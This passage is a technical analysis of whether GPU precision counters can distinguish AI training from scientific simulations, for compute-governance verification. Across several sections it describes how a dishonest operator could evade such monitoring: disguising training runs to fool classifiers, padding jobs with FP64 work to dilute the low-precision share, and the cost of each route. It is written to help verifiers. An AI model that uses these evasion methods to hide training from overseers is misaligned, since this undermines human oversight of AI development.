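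The jobs also differ in how steadily they use the GPUs. Cankur and colleagues calculated a score that is 0 when utilisation is constant and approaches 1 when it comes in short bursts. The median was 0.25 for jobs with tensor and FP32 activity and 0.60 for jobs with FP64 alone. Heim and colleagues expect large training runs to have fairly constant utilisation, so the lower score is consistent with many of the tensor and FP32 jobs being AI. An operator could use steadiness as a second signal when the precision mix is unclear.

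The published totals imply that at least 14,500 jobs, about a fifth, did not pass the threshold for any pipe. These jobs ran on the GPUs but did so little floating-point arithmetic that their precision mix is meaningless. It is also surprising that almost none of the jobs that used FP64 passed the FP32 threshold, because the FP32 field includes integer work and both LAMMPS and MILC mix FP32 with FP64. Because of these uncertainties, an operator should run programs of known type and check the counter readings before setting any thresholds.

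The study counts jobs rather than computing time. About 85% of the jobs used a single node with four GPUs, and each of these counts as much in the table as a job on a thousand GPUs. The 10% of jobs that look like AI could therefore account for much more or much less than 10% of the machine's computing time.

### KempnerPulse, a monitor that already sorts jobs

At least one monitoring tool already applies a precision rule. KempnerPulse, the dashboard from the Kempner Institute, reads DCGM and puts each GPU into one of twelve categories every time the display refreshes. It tries the rules in a fixed order and uses the first that matches. According to the Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, the ones that matter here come in this order, after a check for idle GPUs:

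| Label | Tensor activity | FP64 activity | Multiprocessor activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor-heavy compute | at least 50% | any | at least 60% |
| Tensor compute | at least 15% | any | at least 40% |
| FP64 / HPC compute | below the tensor rules | at least 20% | at least 50% |

The institute describes the HPC (high-performance computing) category as scientific work in double precision. It associates the tensor-heavy label with training deep neural networks or running large ones, and the milder tensor label with mixed precision.

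KempnerPulse checks its tensor rule before its FP64 rule, so it can mislabel simulations that use tensor cores. For example, it would label a materials code "tensor compute" if the code had 30% tensor activity, all of it in FP64, and 40% activity on the FP64 vector pipe. The dashboard can display a separate counter for FP64 tensor work on chips that have one, but the classification does not use it. Putting the FP64 rule first would fix this case, as long as ordinary training runs stay below 20% FP64.

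The 20% threshold also misses simulations that spend most of their time waiting for memory. The A100s that Austin and colleagues studied can move 1.555 trillion bytes per second to and from memory, and about 80% of that in practice. To reach 20% FP64 activity, a program has to perform 1.94 trillion operations per second, or about 1.6 operations for each byte moved at that practical rate. A program that does less arithmetic per byte cannot reach the threshold, however well optimized it is. Austin and colleagues found that FP64 work on Perlmutter had a broad peak near 2 operations per byte, so many real simulations are close to this limit. KempnerPulse might label such a job "compute-heavy", because it counts multiprocessors as active even while they wait for data.

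These failures matter little for the tool's purpose of helping users see whether their jobs make good use of the GPUs. The Kempner Institute bases its thresholds on NVIDIA's guidance, but the guidance it lists covers multiprocessor, memory and tensor activity and includes no figure for FP64. The dashboard uses about 8% of one processor core, according to the project's own page. KempnerPulse is useful evidence that continuous sorting is practical, but not that the labels are accurate enough to report someone to a regulator.

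### A simple decision rule

A better rule would compare FP64 with low-precision matrix work over the whole job, instead of requiring either to reach a fixed level at one moment. It needs two quantities, each an average over all the job's GPUs and its whole running time:

H = FP64 vector activity + FP64 tensor activity

L = general tensor activity − FP64 tensor activity

H measures high-precision work, and L measures all the tensor work that is not FP64. The share L / (H + L) then leads to one of four results:

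1. If H + L is below 0.05, the job does too little relevant arithmetic to classify.
2. If the share is at least 0.9, the job is probably AI.
3. If the share is at most 0.1, the job is probably a simulation.
4. Otherwise, the operator asks the user what the job is.

The operator should also check whether most of L comes from integer work, since FP64 emulation can produce that. The cut-off values here are illustrative, and an operator would have to set the real ones using jobs of known type. The rule leaves out the FP32 field because both kinds of job use FP32.

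Suppose a simulation of a new material runs on H200s with FP64 vector activity of 0.20 and general tensor activity of 0.30, with all the tensor activity in FP64. Then H is 0.50, L is 0 and the share is 0, so the rule classes the job as a simulation. A language model that trains mostly in FP8 might have general tensor activity of 0.45 and no FP64 activity of either kind. Then H is 0, L is 0.45 and the share is 1, so the rule classes the job as AI. The rule doesn't need an FP8 counter because it calculates L by subtraction.

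Jobs on the A100 are harder to sort because the Perlmutter data contain only the general tensor field. The operator can calculate the share twice, once as if all tensor work were FP64 and once as if none were, and accept the result only when both calculations agree. For the simulation above, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6 (0.30 / 0.50), so the operator would have to ask about the job. Jobs that use only the FP64 pipe, 44% of those in the March 2025 data, would mostly pass as simulations without questions.

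Neither Perlmutter study compared the counters with a list of what the jobs really were, so nobody can calculate this rule's error rate from them. Applying the rule only to large jobs would limit the number of errors. If the rule mislabeled 5% of all the jobs in the March data, nearly 3,800 jobs would have the wrong label in a month. Ignoring single-node jobs would reduce that to under 600, and a threshold of several hundred GPUs would leave few enough doubtful cases for staff to examine individually. The operator would also need to combine successive jobs from the same account, because Perlmutter's queue stops every job after 48 hours and a long training run has to run as a series of jobs.

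### Precision in US export rules

US export rules offer a legal precedent for treating number width as a sign of what a computer is for. They measure conventional computers by Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, so a chip's FP16 and FP8 circuits add nothing to the total. The exporter multiplies each processor's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by 0.9 for a vector processor or 0.3 for any other kind, and adds up the results.

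For AI chips, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that writes these rules, introduced Total Processing Performance (TPP) in October 2023:

TPP = peak rate in trillions of operations per second × number of bits

Exporters calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) using whichever number format gives the highest result. The rule placed chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its most restricted group. A January 2026 rule on exports to China still used TPP. It offered case-by-case review to chips that had a TPP below 21,000 and met a limit on memory speed.

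| Chip | TPP from FP64 tensor work | TPP from FP16 tensor work |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 19.5 × 64 = 1,248 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 |
| H200 | 67 × 64 = 4,288 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 |

Both chips exceed 4,800 because of their 16-bit performance, and would fall below it on their FP64 performance alone. The rule therefore restricts them because of the arithmetic that AI training uses, though they are also good for simulation.

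APP and TPP measure a chip's peak performance. An H200 has the same TPP whether it is modelling the climate or training a language model, so neither metric can sort jobs. Applying the TPP formula to a job's measured operations would also work poorly, because it gives an FP64 operation four times the weight of a 16-bit one. If all the tensor work on Perlmutter was in 16-bit formats, this weighting would lower the share of low-precision work from 87% to 70%. A limit meant for AI training should count low-precision operations without giving extra weight to the FP64 work of simulations.

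## The case against relying on precision

The Perlmutter data come from users who had no reason to disguise their jobs. Researchers who study how states could check each other's compliance with AI agreements have to assume that someone is cheating, and they put little trust in precision. Some of their doubt is about telling AI training from inference (running a trained model), which is a different task. But they also worry that a cheat could change the readings without giving up too much, and that worry also applies to telling training from simulation.

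### What the low rating covers

Scher and Thiergart (2024) rated dozens of possible checks in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. One of their example goals is to verify that a known set of chips is not carrying out a large training run. They expect the cheater to be a state with plenty of money and skill, and suggest imagining the United States and China checking each other under a bilateral agreement.

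Scher and Thiergart give numerical precision the lowest of their three ratings, "Low", as a signal for telling training from inference. They think the difference some people expect, with training in a higher-precision format such as BF16 and inference in a lower one such as FP8, is too unreliable. They note that Inflection AI had already trained a large language model in FP8 by 2023. DeepSeek-V3 was later trained mostly in FP8 and Nemotron 3 Super in a 4-bit format, so a low-precision format no longer suggests inference.

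In the same entry, Scher and Thiergart say that low precision may be more common in AI than in other work. This is a cautious version of the case for using precision to tell AI from simulations, and they neither rate it nor reject it. Elsewhere they expect many of the methods for telling one AI job from another to help tell AI from other work. Their "Low" rating is not a verdict on whether precision can identify a simulation.

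Their ratings for the other signals in the group help to show what "Low" means:

| Signal | Rating | Time to put in place | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on data traffic between groups of chips | High | under 1 year | training methods that need less traffic |
| Chip utilisation | Medium | under 1 year | a cheat can train less efficiently |
| Power draw | Medium | under 1 year | same as utilisation |
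| Changes to the weights in memory | Medium | under 3 years | no clear way to measure them |
| Number of chips in a job | Low | under 1 year | a state can split one run into many jobs |
| Numerical precision | Low | under 1 year | training and inference use the same formats |

Scher and Thiergart define "High" as having no major technical obstacle that they know of. "Medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably solve the remaining problems in a year, and "Low" means that a method is politically intractable or a very difficult technical project. Neither precision nor the number of chips in a job fits the definition of "Low" well, since operators can already read the precision counters and anyone with access can count the chips. Both ratings seem to reflect how little the signal would prove. Scher and Thiergart call their estimates quick and preliminary and have low confidence in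 most of them, so the exact rating matters less than the reason for it.

That reason does make precision less useful on a shared supercomputer. The decision rule in the previous section can label a job "probably AI" but not "probably training". If the law restricts training but not inference, an operator who has used precision to set aside the simulations still needs another way to tell which of the remaining jobs are training.

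The highest-rated signal in the table would be hard to use on such a machine. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing chips into groups of about 128 and limiting traffic between groups to about one megabit per second. This is enough for a language model's input and output text, but far too little for the gradients that the groups would have to exchange during training. The same limit would also stop most large simulations, because their nodes usually exchange the values at the edges of their regions at every time step.

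### Combining precision with other signals

Heim and colleagues are more hopeful about precision, but they suggest using it only alongside other evidence. In their proposal, a cloud provider would first check how many chips a customer rents, of what type, and how long the chips run, because the customer can hardly falsify these facts. The provider would then confirm the identity of the few customers with enough hardware for a very large training run and ask what the job is. It would compare the answer with technical measurements, using either fixed thresholds or a classifier trained on labelled jobs from the same hardware.

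Classifiers trained on a public dataset from the MIT Supercloud, which contains readings from more than 3,000 jobs on AI chips, have distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. But the people who built datasets like this mostly ran the jobs themselves, probably with more uniform software than real customers use, and on only a few hardware configurations, so accuracy could be lower on a working cloud.

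The classifier's accuracy would also decline unless the provider kept updating it, because developers change their algorithms and hardware. For example, a rule that counted only 16-bit matrix work would have made sense in 2020 but could miss a model that trains in FP8 today. The rule in the previous section avoids this problem because it counts all tensor work outside FP64.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists classifying workloads and verifying them as separate open problems. The Perlmutter results suggest that precision would help a supercomputer centre classify its users' jobs, but they are much weaker evidence that one government could use precision to verify another's account of its machines.

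AI companies that own their data centres fall between these cases. Heim and colleagues point out that the customer and the provider are effectively the same organisation and may have an incentive to collude. They suggest regulators may need whistleblower schemes or direct inspections for such companies.

### Signatures recorded under inspection

Inspection is also the basis of the alternative that Scher and Thiergart prefer to ordinary classification. They would compare a machine's readings with earlier readings from the same machine, taken while an inspector could see the code:

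1. The operator runs a permitted job, such as inference with a particular language model on 128 chips.
2. An inspector reads the code to confirm what the job is, and records its power draw, network traffic, numerical precision and similar measurements. These form the job's signature.
3. The inspector gives up access to the code, and the verifier compares later readings with the signature.
4. If the readings move too far from every permitted signature, the inspector looks at the code again.

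They rate this method "High" and think it would take less than two years to put in place. They list precision as one of the measurements, so they do see a use for it when the verifier knows what the reading should be.

Signature matching has two advantages over a classifier that a verifier trains on its own machines. First, the signature comes from the machine being checked, whereas readings from the verifier's machines may not resemble those from another country that uses unfamiliar software, models or even chips. Second, a signature is much harder to evade, because a hidden training run has to reproduce the power draw, traffic and precision of one particular job rather than just look unlike training.

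The main drawback is that an inspector has to see some of a country's most secret material. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site with limited contact with their home country. The operator could reduce the exposure by running the model on harmless data, since a model answering questions about sport should produce much the same readings as one answering questions about cybersecurity. But the inspector also needs to be sure that the code they are shown is the code running on the chips, and it is unclear how much access that would take.

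Nobody knows how stable the signatures would be, either. The same model might leave a different signature on 16 chips than on 128, and the operator would need a new inspection for each new kind of job. Scher and Thiergart are optimistic because earlier studies have recognised jobs from power and similar readings, but nobody in those studies was trying to deceive the classifier.

They designed the method with inference in mind, because they expect a few popular models to occupy a large share of all AI chips. Scientific machines have more varied workloads. Perlmutter's users run more than 650 applications, and one application can behave differently depending on its grid size and the physics it includes. A verifier could ignore small jobs and record signatures only for codes that run on hundreds of GPUs. This would work well for a weather service that runs the same forecast model several times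 a day, but badly for machines that simulate nuclear weapons, since no state is likely to let a rival's inspectors read that code.

### A classifier that does without precision

Rahman and Tajdari tested how well a verifier could do with much simpler data. Their classifier uses only the nine basic readings that every recent NVIDIA GPU provides, such as power draw, memory use and clock speed, to decide whether the GPU is training a model. None of these readings shows numerical precision.

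They collected 1,404 runs on nine NVIDIA GPU models from four chip generations:

| Kind of run | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary AI training | 446 |
| Disguised AI training | 421 |
| AI inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Rendering and video | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

The classifier divides the readings into 30-second windows and calculates 166 features for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rises and falls. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then labels the readings as training or not. It was right 98.2% of the time: it identified 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.1% of everything else.

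Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier only on windows from runs that were not in its training data, but that data could include other runs of the same job. They therefore also ran a harder test, using only honest jobs, in which the training data included no runs of the job being tested. Average accuracy was 97.6%. When they left one GPU model out of the training data and tested on that model, accuracy on undisguised jobs was at least 99.4%.

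They then spent five rounds alternately inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to catch them:

| Test | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Disguises the classifier had learned from | 100% |
| New disguises, on average | 95.2% |
| New disguises on several GPUs at once | 99.6–100% |
| New disguises by someone who had studied the classifier | 43–87% |

The lowest figure, 43%, was for a light form of fine-tuning that changes few of a model's parameters. This takes far less computing power than training a large model from scratch, so missing it matters less for a rule about very large runs. The figure for disguised fine-tuning of whole models was 87%. Few opponents would have studied the classifier, but a state might manage to steal a copy.

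Before it was retrained, however, the classifier had learned only from honest jobs, and it missed one of the disguises every time. Its later success depended on having examples of disguises to learn from. Nobody has published a similar contest for precision counters. Like the original classifier, a precision rule that an operator has tuned on honest jobs has not been fitted to disguises, so its accuracy on those jobs doesn't show how well it would detect one.

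The study is also weak evidence about simulations. The 65 scientific runs include tasks such as Fourier transforms, which split a signal into its frequencies, and n-body simulations, which follow bodies that attract one another. Across the whole study, runs averaged just under three minutes, and none used more than eight GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari do not report a separate error rate for the scientific runs. Even if the classifier judged all 65 correctly, its true error rate on similar jobs could still be as high as 4.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The real uncertainty is greater, because repeated runs of the same few programs are less informative than runs of 65 different programs.

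Rahman and Tajdari's physical argument does not show that training can be told apart from simulation either, because it compares training only with inference. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as inference on the same token because of the backward pass, and they expect the extra energy to remain visible however well a developer hides everything else. But a large simulation can also fill a GPU's memory and draw a lot of power for days, so a classifier that relies on memory and power could confuse it with training. The FP64 counter would be most useful in this case.

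Another of Rahman and Tajdari's tests, however, suggests that an average such as the precision mix will not be enough to separate training from inference. They ran 286 configurations that did no training, nearly all of them ordinary inference, and measured how much arithmetic each did per byte of memory traffic. About 35% fell within the range of training. They concluded that a classifier has to look at how readings change over time, which the precision mix of a whole job does not show.

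The paper suggests adding DCGM's tensor readings to its nine signals but does not test this. The combination would be worth testing, with the FP64 counters included, on a large sample of real simulations, because the two kinds of data have different weaknesses. With the nine signals alone, a simulation may be mistaken for training, while precision data does not distinguish training from inference.

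All of these methods need readings that the operator cannot forge, and the verifier must also know that nobody has replaced the classifier with a more lenient one. Power has an advantage because a verifier can measure it outside the chip. In 49 runs on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power readings with those of a meter at the wall socket. The two agreed well for undisguised jobs, and some disguises that were hard to detect in the GPU's readings noticeably increased the power drawn at the wall. No comparable outside meter exists for the share of FP64 arithmetic, so a verifier who uses precision depends more on the security of the chip.

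### The price of avoiding low-precision units

Even genuine readings may mislead, because a developer can add pointless FP64 work to a training run. FP64 activity is therefore good evidence of a simulation only if the user is honest. Heim and colleagues also expect that some customers might try to hide training by using unusual number formats.

Faking the absence of low-precision matrix work is much harder. A developer who barely uses the tensor cores in 16-bit or narrower formats has to train the model on slower circuits. The table shows how much slower, using peak rates from NVIDIA's data sheets in trillions of operations per second. These rates exclude the speed-up that NVIDIA offers for matrices in which half the entries are zero. NVIDIA lists the B300's rates for a board of eight chips, so the B300 figures here are one-eighth of those listed.

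| Chip | 16-bit tensor | FP32 vector | Fastest FP64 | Slowdown by the cheapest route | A 90-day run would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 16 times | 3.9 years |
| H100 | 989 | 67 | 67 | 15 times | 3.6 years |
| B300 | about 2,250 | about 75 | about 1.3 | 30 times | 7.4 years |

On the A100 and H100, FP32 and FP64 have the same peak speed, but FP32 takes half the memory, so it is more practical. The B300 has so little FP64 hardware that a run in FP64 would be more than 1,700 times slower, so FP32 is the only realistic choice. The slowdowns on the H100 and B300 would be twice as large if measured against training in FP8.

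A developer could keep to the original schedule by using more chips. It would need 160,000 A100s to do the work of 10,000, along with the power to run them. A state might be able to afford that, but it would have easier ways to cheat, such as hiding 10,000 chips from the verifier.

These are ratios of peak rates, and the real slowdown could be smaller. Scher and Thiergart use the example of a training run that achieves 40% of a chip's peak. Slower circuits spend less of their time waiting for data, so a run in FP32 might achieve a higher percentage. If it reached 80%, the slowdown on an A100 would be eight times, and a 90-day run would take about two years. But FP32 numbers take up twice as much memory as 16-bit ones, which would reduce that gain.

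The calculation also assumes that the verifier monitors every fast route. The A100's vector units can do 78 trillion FP16 operations per second, which would reduce the slowdown to fourfold, so the FP16 vector field must also be near zero. BF16 vector work runs at half the FP16 rate and may not raise that field. If it appears as FP32 instead, it would leave a gap with an eightfold slowdown. A verifier could check how the chip reports BF16 work by running a test program on it before setting any limits.

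The A100 has no separate counter for each tensor format, but this matters less here than for sorting ordinary jobs. If the general tensor field is near zero, the chip is not doing matrix work on its tensor cores in any format. Many simulations would pass this check, including most of the Perlmutter jobs that used only the FP64 vector pipe. A simulation that uses the tensor cores for FP64 would fail, and the operator would have to explain it another way.

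### Shares and totals

A cheat bears the full burden of evasion only if the verifier limits the amount of low-precision work. The rule in the previous section limits its share, which is easier to get around. The language model in the earlier example had low-precision activity (L) of 0.45 and no FP64 activity (H). Adding FP64 activity of a little over 0.05 would bring its low-precision share below 0.9, and the rule would then class the job as doubtful instead of AI. Only a dishonest user would benefit from this, by getting the chance to give a false explanation.

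Disguising training as a simulation is harder, because FP64 activity (H) would have to be at least nine times low-precision activity (L). Even with H at 1, L could be no more than 0.11, about a quarter of its previous level, so a 90-day run would take a year. If a chip can keep its FP64 vector and tensor units fully busy at the same time, H could reach 2 and the run would take six months.

Scher and Thiergart think a state could easily accept 20% slower training and might not be deterred even if training took twice as long. By that standard, a share rule offers little protection against a state, though the added cost would matter to a paying customer. Heim and colleagues describe the likely loss from fooling precision counters as moderate, which is more consistent with a twofold to fourfold slowdown than with a sixteenfold one.

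A verifier who expects cheating should therefore limit the total number of low-precision operations, not their share of all operations, because adding FP64 work lowers the share without reducing the total. A job that needs 10²⁶ operations still has to perform them, and any it performs in low precision count toward the limit.

Such a limit fits well with what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which an operator shows that too little computing time remains unexplained for a forbidden training run. Evidence of what the chips did can leave room for hidden work, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A run that nominally takes 10²⁵ operations may really use 1.5 × 10²⁵, and an operator could pass off other work as this repetition. Evidence that the chips could not have done the forbidden training avoids this problem.

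Suppose an operator has 10,000 H100s, and trustworthy totals for a whole year show average low-precision tensor activity of 1%, with no FP16 or BF16 work on the vector units. The tensor cores did about 3 × 10²⁴ low-precision operations. The FP32 units could have added at most 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, and the FP64 tensor units another 2.1 × 10²⁵, if both ran at their peak rates all year. The total is therefore at most about 4.5 × 10²⁵, less than half of the 10²⁶ operations in the former US reporting rule. The verifier can reach this conclusion without knowing what the jobs were or trusting what the operator says about them.

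The same method cannot show that an operator has broken the rules. If low-precision activity had been 30%, the chips would have done enough arithmetic in just over a year to train a very large model, but inference, or simulations that use low-precision units heavily, could account for all of it. An honest operator running such simulations would need another way to prove it.

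## Simulations in low precision and AI work in high precision

The number of honest operators in this position would depend on why simulations use FP64. If the physics requires it, few large simulations will ever resemble training, but if it is partly a habit, more of them will as developers look for speed. Mallikarjun Shankar of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, quoted by insideHPC, gave the usual view that a simulation should represent the world as precisely as possible, so "you want all 64 bits". Many users do want that precision in the answer, but a program can often deliver it while doing most of its arithmetic in 16 or 32 bits.

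### Iterative refinement

The clearest example is the solution of a system of linear equations, Ax = b, where A is a known matrix, b a known list of numbers and x the list of unknowns. The standard method factorises A into two triangular matrices, L and U. For n unknowns this takes about ⅔n³ operations, but once the factors exist, solving for x takes only about 2n². Mixed-precision iterative refinement does the expensive part in low precision and then repairs the answer:

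1. Factorise A in low precision and use the factors to get a first estimate of x.
2. Compute the residual, r = b − Ax, in FP64. It would be zero if the estimate were exact.
3. Use the same low-precision factors to solve Ad = r for a correction d.
4. Add d to x in FP64, and repeat from step 2 until the residual is small enough.

The equations 3u + v = 1 and 2u + 5v = 1 have the exact solution u = 4/13 and v = 1/13. Suppose the low-precision arithmetic keeps three significant decimal digits, roughly as FP16 does. To remove u from the second equation, the solver subtracts 0.667 times the first, which leaves 4.33v = 0.333. This gives v = 0.0769 and then u = 0.308.

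Putting these values back into the equations at full precision gives residuals of −0.0009 and −0.0005. The solver already has the factors 0.667 and 4.33, so it can quickly compute corrections of −0.000308 for u and 0.0000231 for v.

| Stage | u | v | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 0.308 | 0.0769 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| After one correction | 0.307692 | 0.0769231 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| After two corrections | 0.307692308 | 0.0769230769 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

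Each correction is accurate to about three digits, so each pass adds about three digits to the answer, and four or five passes reach the limit of FP64. The solver has to compute the residual in high precision. If it kept only three digits, the left side of the first equation would come to 1.00 instead of 1.0009, the residual would be zero, and the solver would stop at its first estimate.

The method can fail if A is ill-conditioned. Each pass multiplies the error by roughly the condition number κ times the rounding error of the low-precision format. FP16's rounding error is about 0.0005, so the basic method becomes unreliable once κ approaches 2,000. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) notes that the corrections then stall or diverge, and recommends GMRES (the generalized minimal residual method). GMRES combines several correction steps to make the residual as small as possible,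 and uses L and U to converge faster. It works with much worse conditioning, though not for every matrix.

NVIDIA includes such a solver in cuSOLVER, its library of linear-algebra routines, so a user can get the speed-up without writing any low-precision code. Dongarra and colleagues, several of whom work at NVIDIA, tested it on a system of 32,000 equations in complex numbers. Speeds are in trillions of operations per second:

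| Chip | FP64 throughout | FP16 with FP64 refinement | Gain in speed | Gain in operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 6.6 | 34.6 | 5.2 times | 6.2 times |
| A100 | 16.9 | 74.6 | 4.4 times | 5.8 times |
| H200 | 42.6 | 124.2 | 2.9 times | 6.8 times |

The speedups are well below the chips' peak ratios of about 15 to 1, probably because the steps outside the large matrix products gain less. But the speedups are still large enough to give anyone with a suitable matrix a legitimate reason to fill the tensor cores with FP16 work.

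### The HPL-MxP benchmark

Supercomputer centres use the same method in a benchmark. High Performance Linpack (HPL), which determines the TOP500 ranking of the fastest machines, solves a dense system of equations in FP64. HPL-MxP solves a similar system to the same accuracy but allows the factorisation to use 16-bit arithmetic. Both scores are the same nominal number of operations, about ⅔n³, divided by the total running time, which for HPL-MxP includes the refinement. The HPL-MxP score therefore measures how fast the machine reaches a 64-bit answer, not how many FP64 operations it performs.

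TOP500 (2026) published these results in June, in exaflop/s (10¹⁸ operations per second):

| Machine | HPL | HPL-MxP | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan, United States | 1.809 | 16.7 | 9.2 |
| Aurora, United States | 1.012 | 11.6 | 11.5 |
| Frontier, United States | 1.353 | 11.4 | 8.4 |
| LineShine, China | 2.198 | 7.92 | 3.6 |

The HPL scores still stood in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown as AI data centers* (2026). LineShine gains least because it has only general-purpose processors and no separate AI chips. SoftBank's CHIE-4 had the highest ratio on the June list, at 24.4. Better software also raises the ratio. The Next Platform (2022) reported a ratio of 6.2 for Frontier on the same hardware.

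These ratios are a poor guide to how much a typical simulation would gain. Lockwood notes in *HPL MxP* that the benchmark generates well-conditioned matrices, which are easy to solve in low precision. It also skips pivoting, the reordering of rows that keeps ordinary factorisation accurate but requires extra communication between nodes. On a large system, the low-precision factorisation takes nearly all the time, so switching it from FP16 to FP8 would roughly double the score for the same answer. After FP8 entries began to appear around November 2025, the organisers required at least 16 bits.

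HPL-MxP gives a better idea of what a counter would show. For a system of n = 32,000 equations in real numbers, the factorisation takes 2.2 × 10¹³ operations. Ten refinement passes, at about 4n² operations each, take 4 × 10¹⁰ in FP64. At an H200's peak rates, the factorisation takes 22 milliseconds on the FP16 tensor units and the refinement takes 1.2 milliseconds on the FP64 vector units. The low-precision share of active time is about 0.95, which is above the 0.9 cut-off in the decision rule proposed earlier, so the rule would class the job as "probably AI". The share is even closer to 1 for larger systems, because the operations in the factorisation grow with n³ and those in each refinement pass only with n².

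### Simulations that use less than FP64

Few real simulations consist mostly of dense matrix work. According to *Scaling the memory wall using mixed-precision* (2025), a few applications dominated by such work have gained substantially from formats like FP16, but memory speed limits most simulations, and the practical gain for them remains largely unclear. Switching from FP64 to FP32 can still make a memory-limited program up to twice as fast, because each number takes half as long to fetch. This speedup doesn't require tensor cores, so a simulation that stops using FP64 does not necessarily resemble AI work.

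Weather forecasting is the best-known case. In *Single Precision in Weather Forecasting Models* (2017), Váňa, Düben and colleagues converted almost all the variables in the forecast model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) from FP64 to FP32. The model ran about 40% more efficiently, with no noticeable loss of accuracy in year-long simulations or medium-range forecasts. ECMWF adopted FP32 for its operational forecasts in 2021 and used the freed computing time to go from 91 to 137 vertical levels in its ensemble forecasts (sets of forecasts from slightly different starting points). Forecasters never know the starting state of the atmosphere to seven digits, which is roughly the precision of FP32, so the extra digits in FP64 added little to the forecast.

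Molecular dynamics, which follows the motion of individual atoms, moved to FP32 earlier. GROMACS, a widely used program, stores positions, velocities and forces in FP32 by default and keeps FP64 for a few sensitive sums. According to its manual, using FP64 throughout increases running time by 20% to 100%, while using FP32 for everything would noticeably reduce accuracy. AMBER, another such program, calculates forces in FP32 on GPUs but adds them up as 64-bit integers. Le Grand, Götz and Walker (2013), who introduced this method in *SPFP*, found it faster than adding in FP64 and just as stable. Integer circuits do this addition, so an operator who looks for AMBER's high-precision work with an FP64 counter would miss some of it.

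Lattice quantum chromodynamics, the simulation of quarks and gluons on a grid, spends most of its time solving large systems of equations whose matrices are sparse (mostly zeros). Clark, Babich and colleagues (2010), in *Solving Lattice QCD systems of equations using mixed precision solvers on GPUs*, used a relative of iterative refinement. The solver's central calculation ran at 40 billion operations per second in FP64, 135 billion in FP32 and 212 billion with numbers stored in 16 bits. The solver occasionally recalculated the residual in FP64 and reached full FP64 accuracy. The 16-bit storage mainly reduced memory traffic, while the arithmetic ran on FP32 vector units. A counter would therefore show a lot of FP32 and some FP64, even though most of the data was in 16-bit form.

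Precision has also fallen in the most ambitious simulations. The simulation that won the 2026 Gordon Bell Prize, the main award for supercomputer applications, calculated the electronic structure of FeMoco, a cluster of metal and sulphur atoms that helps an enzyme turn nitrogen into ammonia. According to the abstract quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Chinese Team Wins 2026 ACM Gordon Bell Prize* (2026), the code sustained 1.456 exaflop/s in FP64 and 5.626 exaflop/s in mixed precision, 3.9 times as much, on 20,480 nodes of LineShine. The abstract does not give the narrower formats used or their effect on accuracy.

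The team puts its FP64 speed at 58.9% of the peak, so the peak is about 2.47 exaflop/s. Even if the FP64 circuits had run at that peak throughout the mixed-precision calculation, they could have done only 44% of its operations, so at least 56% must have been in a format narrower than FP64. The team also tuned the code for a second machine, which 赵 (2026), in *祝贺！十人中国超算团队摘下2026年戈登·贝尔奖*, identifies as the Sugon 8000, a cluster of 100,000 AI chips, so the type of chip would have been a poor guide to what kind of job this was.

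More simulation codes may use low-precision arithmetic as FP64 emulation spreads. *Precision Redefined* (Bayraktar, 2025) lists materials science, molecular dynamics and computational chemistry among the fields in which NVIDIA was testing emulation.

FP64 was never universal in scientific computing. The Next Platform notes that some seismic, signal-processing and genomics codes use FP32, and NVIDIA sold its 2012 K10 accelerator without dedicated FP64 cores. Much FP64 use is therefore a choice that developers can revisit, though not in every field. They still have good reason to keep FP64 in codes that have badly conditioned equations or add tiny changes over millions of time steps.

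### AI training in FP64 and FP32

Low precision is a relatively recent choice in AI too. According to The Next Platform, many developers wrote their AI programs in FP64 on NVIDIA's K20X chips, which also date from 2012. Using FP64 sacrificed less speed then, because the K20X ran FP32 only three times as fast as FP64 and had no tensor cores.

Some scientific machine learning models still use high precision. A large group of these are neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Developers train them on quantum-chemical calculations, then use them in molecular simulations as a far faster replacement for those calculations. Two popular programs for this, DeePMD-kit and MACE, use FP64 by default and offer FP32 as an option.

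These networks need more digits than a language model because they learn small differences between large energies. Suppose a group of atoms has a total energy of 100,000 electronvolts and the network has to learn differences of 0.001 electronvolts. Neighbouring FP32 numbers near 100,000 are about 0.008 apart, so FP32 cannot distinguish two total energies that differ by only 0.001. Developers can reduce the problem by subtracting a fixed energy for each atom from the total. The forces also have to be accurate, because they are calculated from the slope of the energy as an atom moves and their rounding errors accumulate over the many steps of the simulation.

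Physics-informed neural networks learn to solve the equations of physics directly, by reducing how much their output violates a given equation. They sometimes settle on a wrong solution. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *FP64 is All You Need* that with FP32 the optimizer met its stopping condition too early, and that with FP64 the same networks went on to the right solution. The usual explanation had been that training got stuck in a poor region.

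A classifier would probably mistake an FP64 run of this kind for a simulation, but this would rarely matter because the runs are small. Training a force model for a week on eight H100s would take about 3.2 × 10²⁰ operations, even if the chips ran at their peak FP64 rate the whole time. The former US reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations is about 300,000 times higher.

Developers also use lower precision to cut costs as these models grow. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (2025) trained UMA, a family of large models of atoms, in BF16 and switched to FP32 only for the final stage. FP64 is therefore used in AI mostly for runs small enough that the slower arithmetic doesn't matter. At the scale a regulator would care about, AI training almost always uses low precision, but simulations use FP64 much less consistently.

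### How the exceptions affect a classifier

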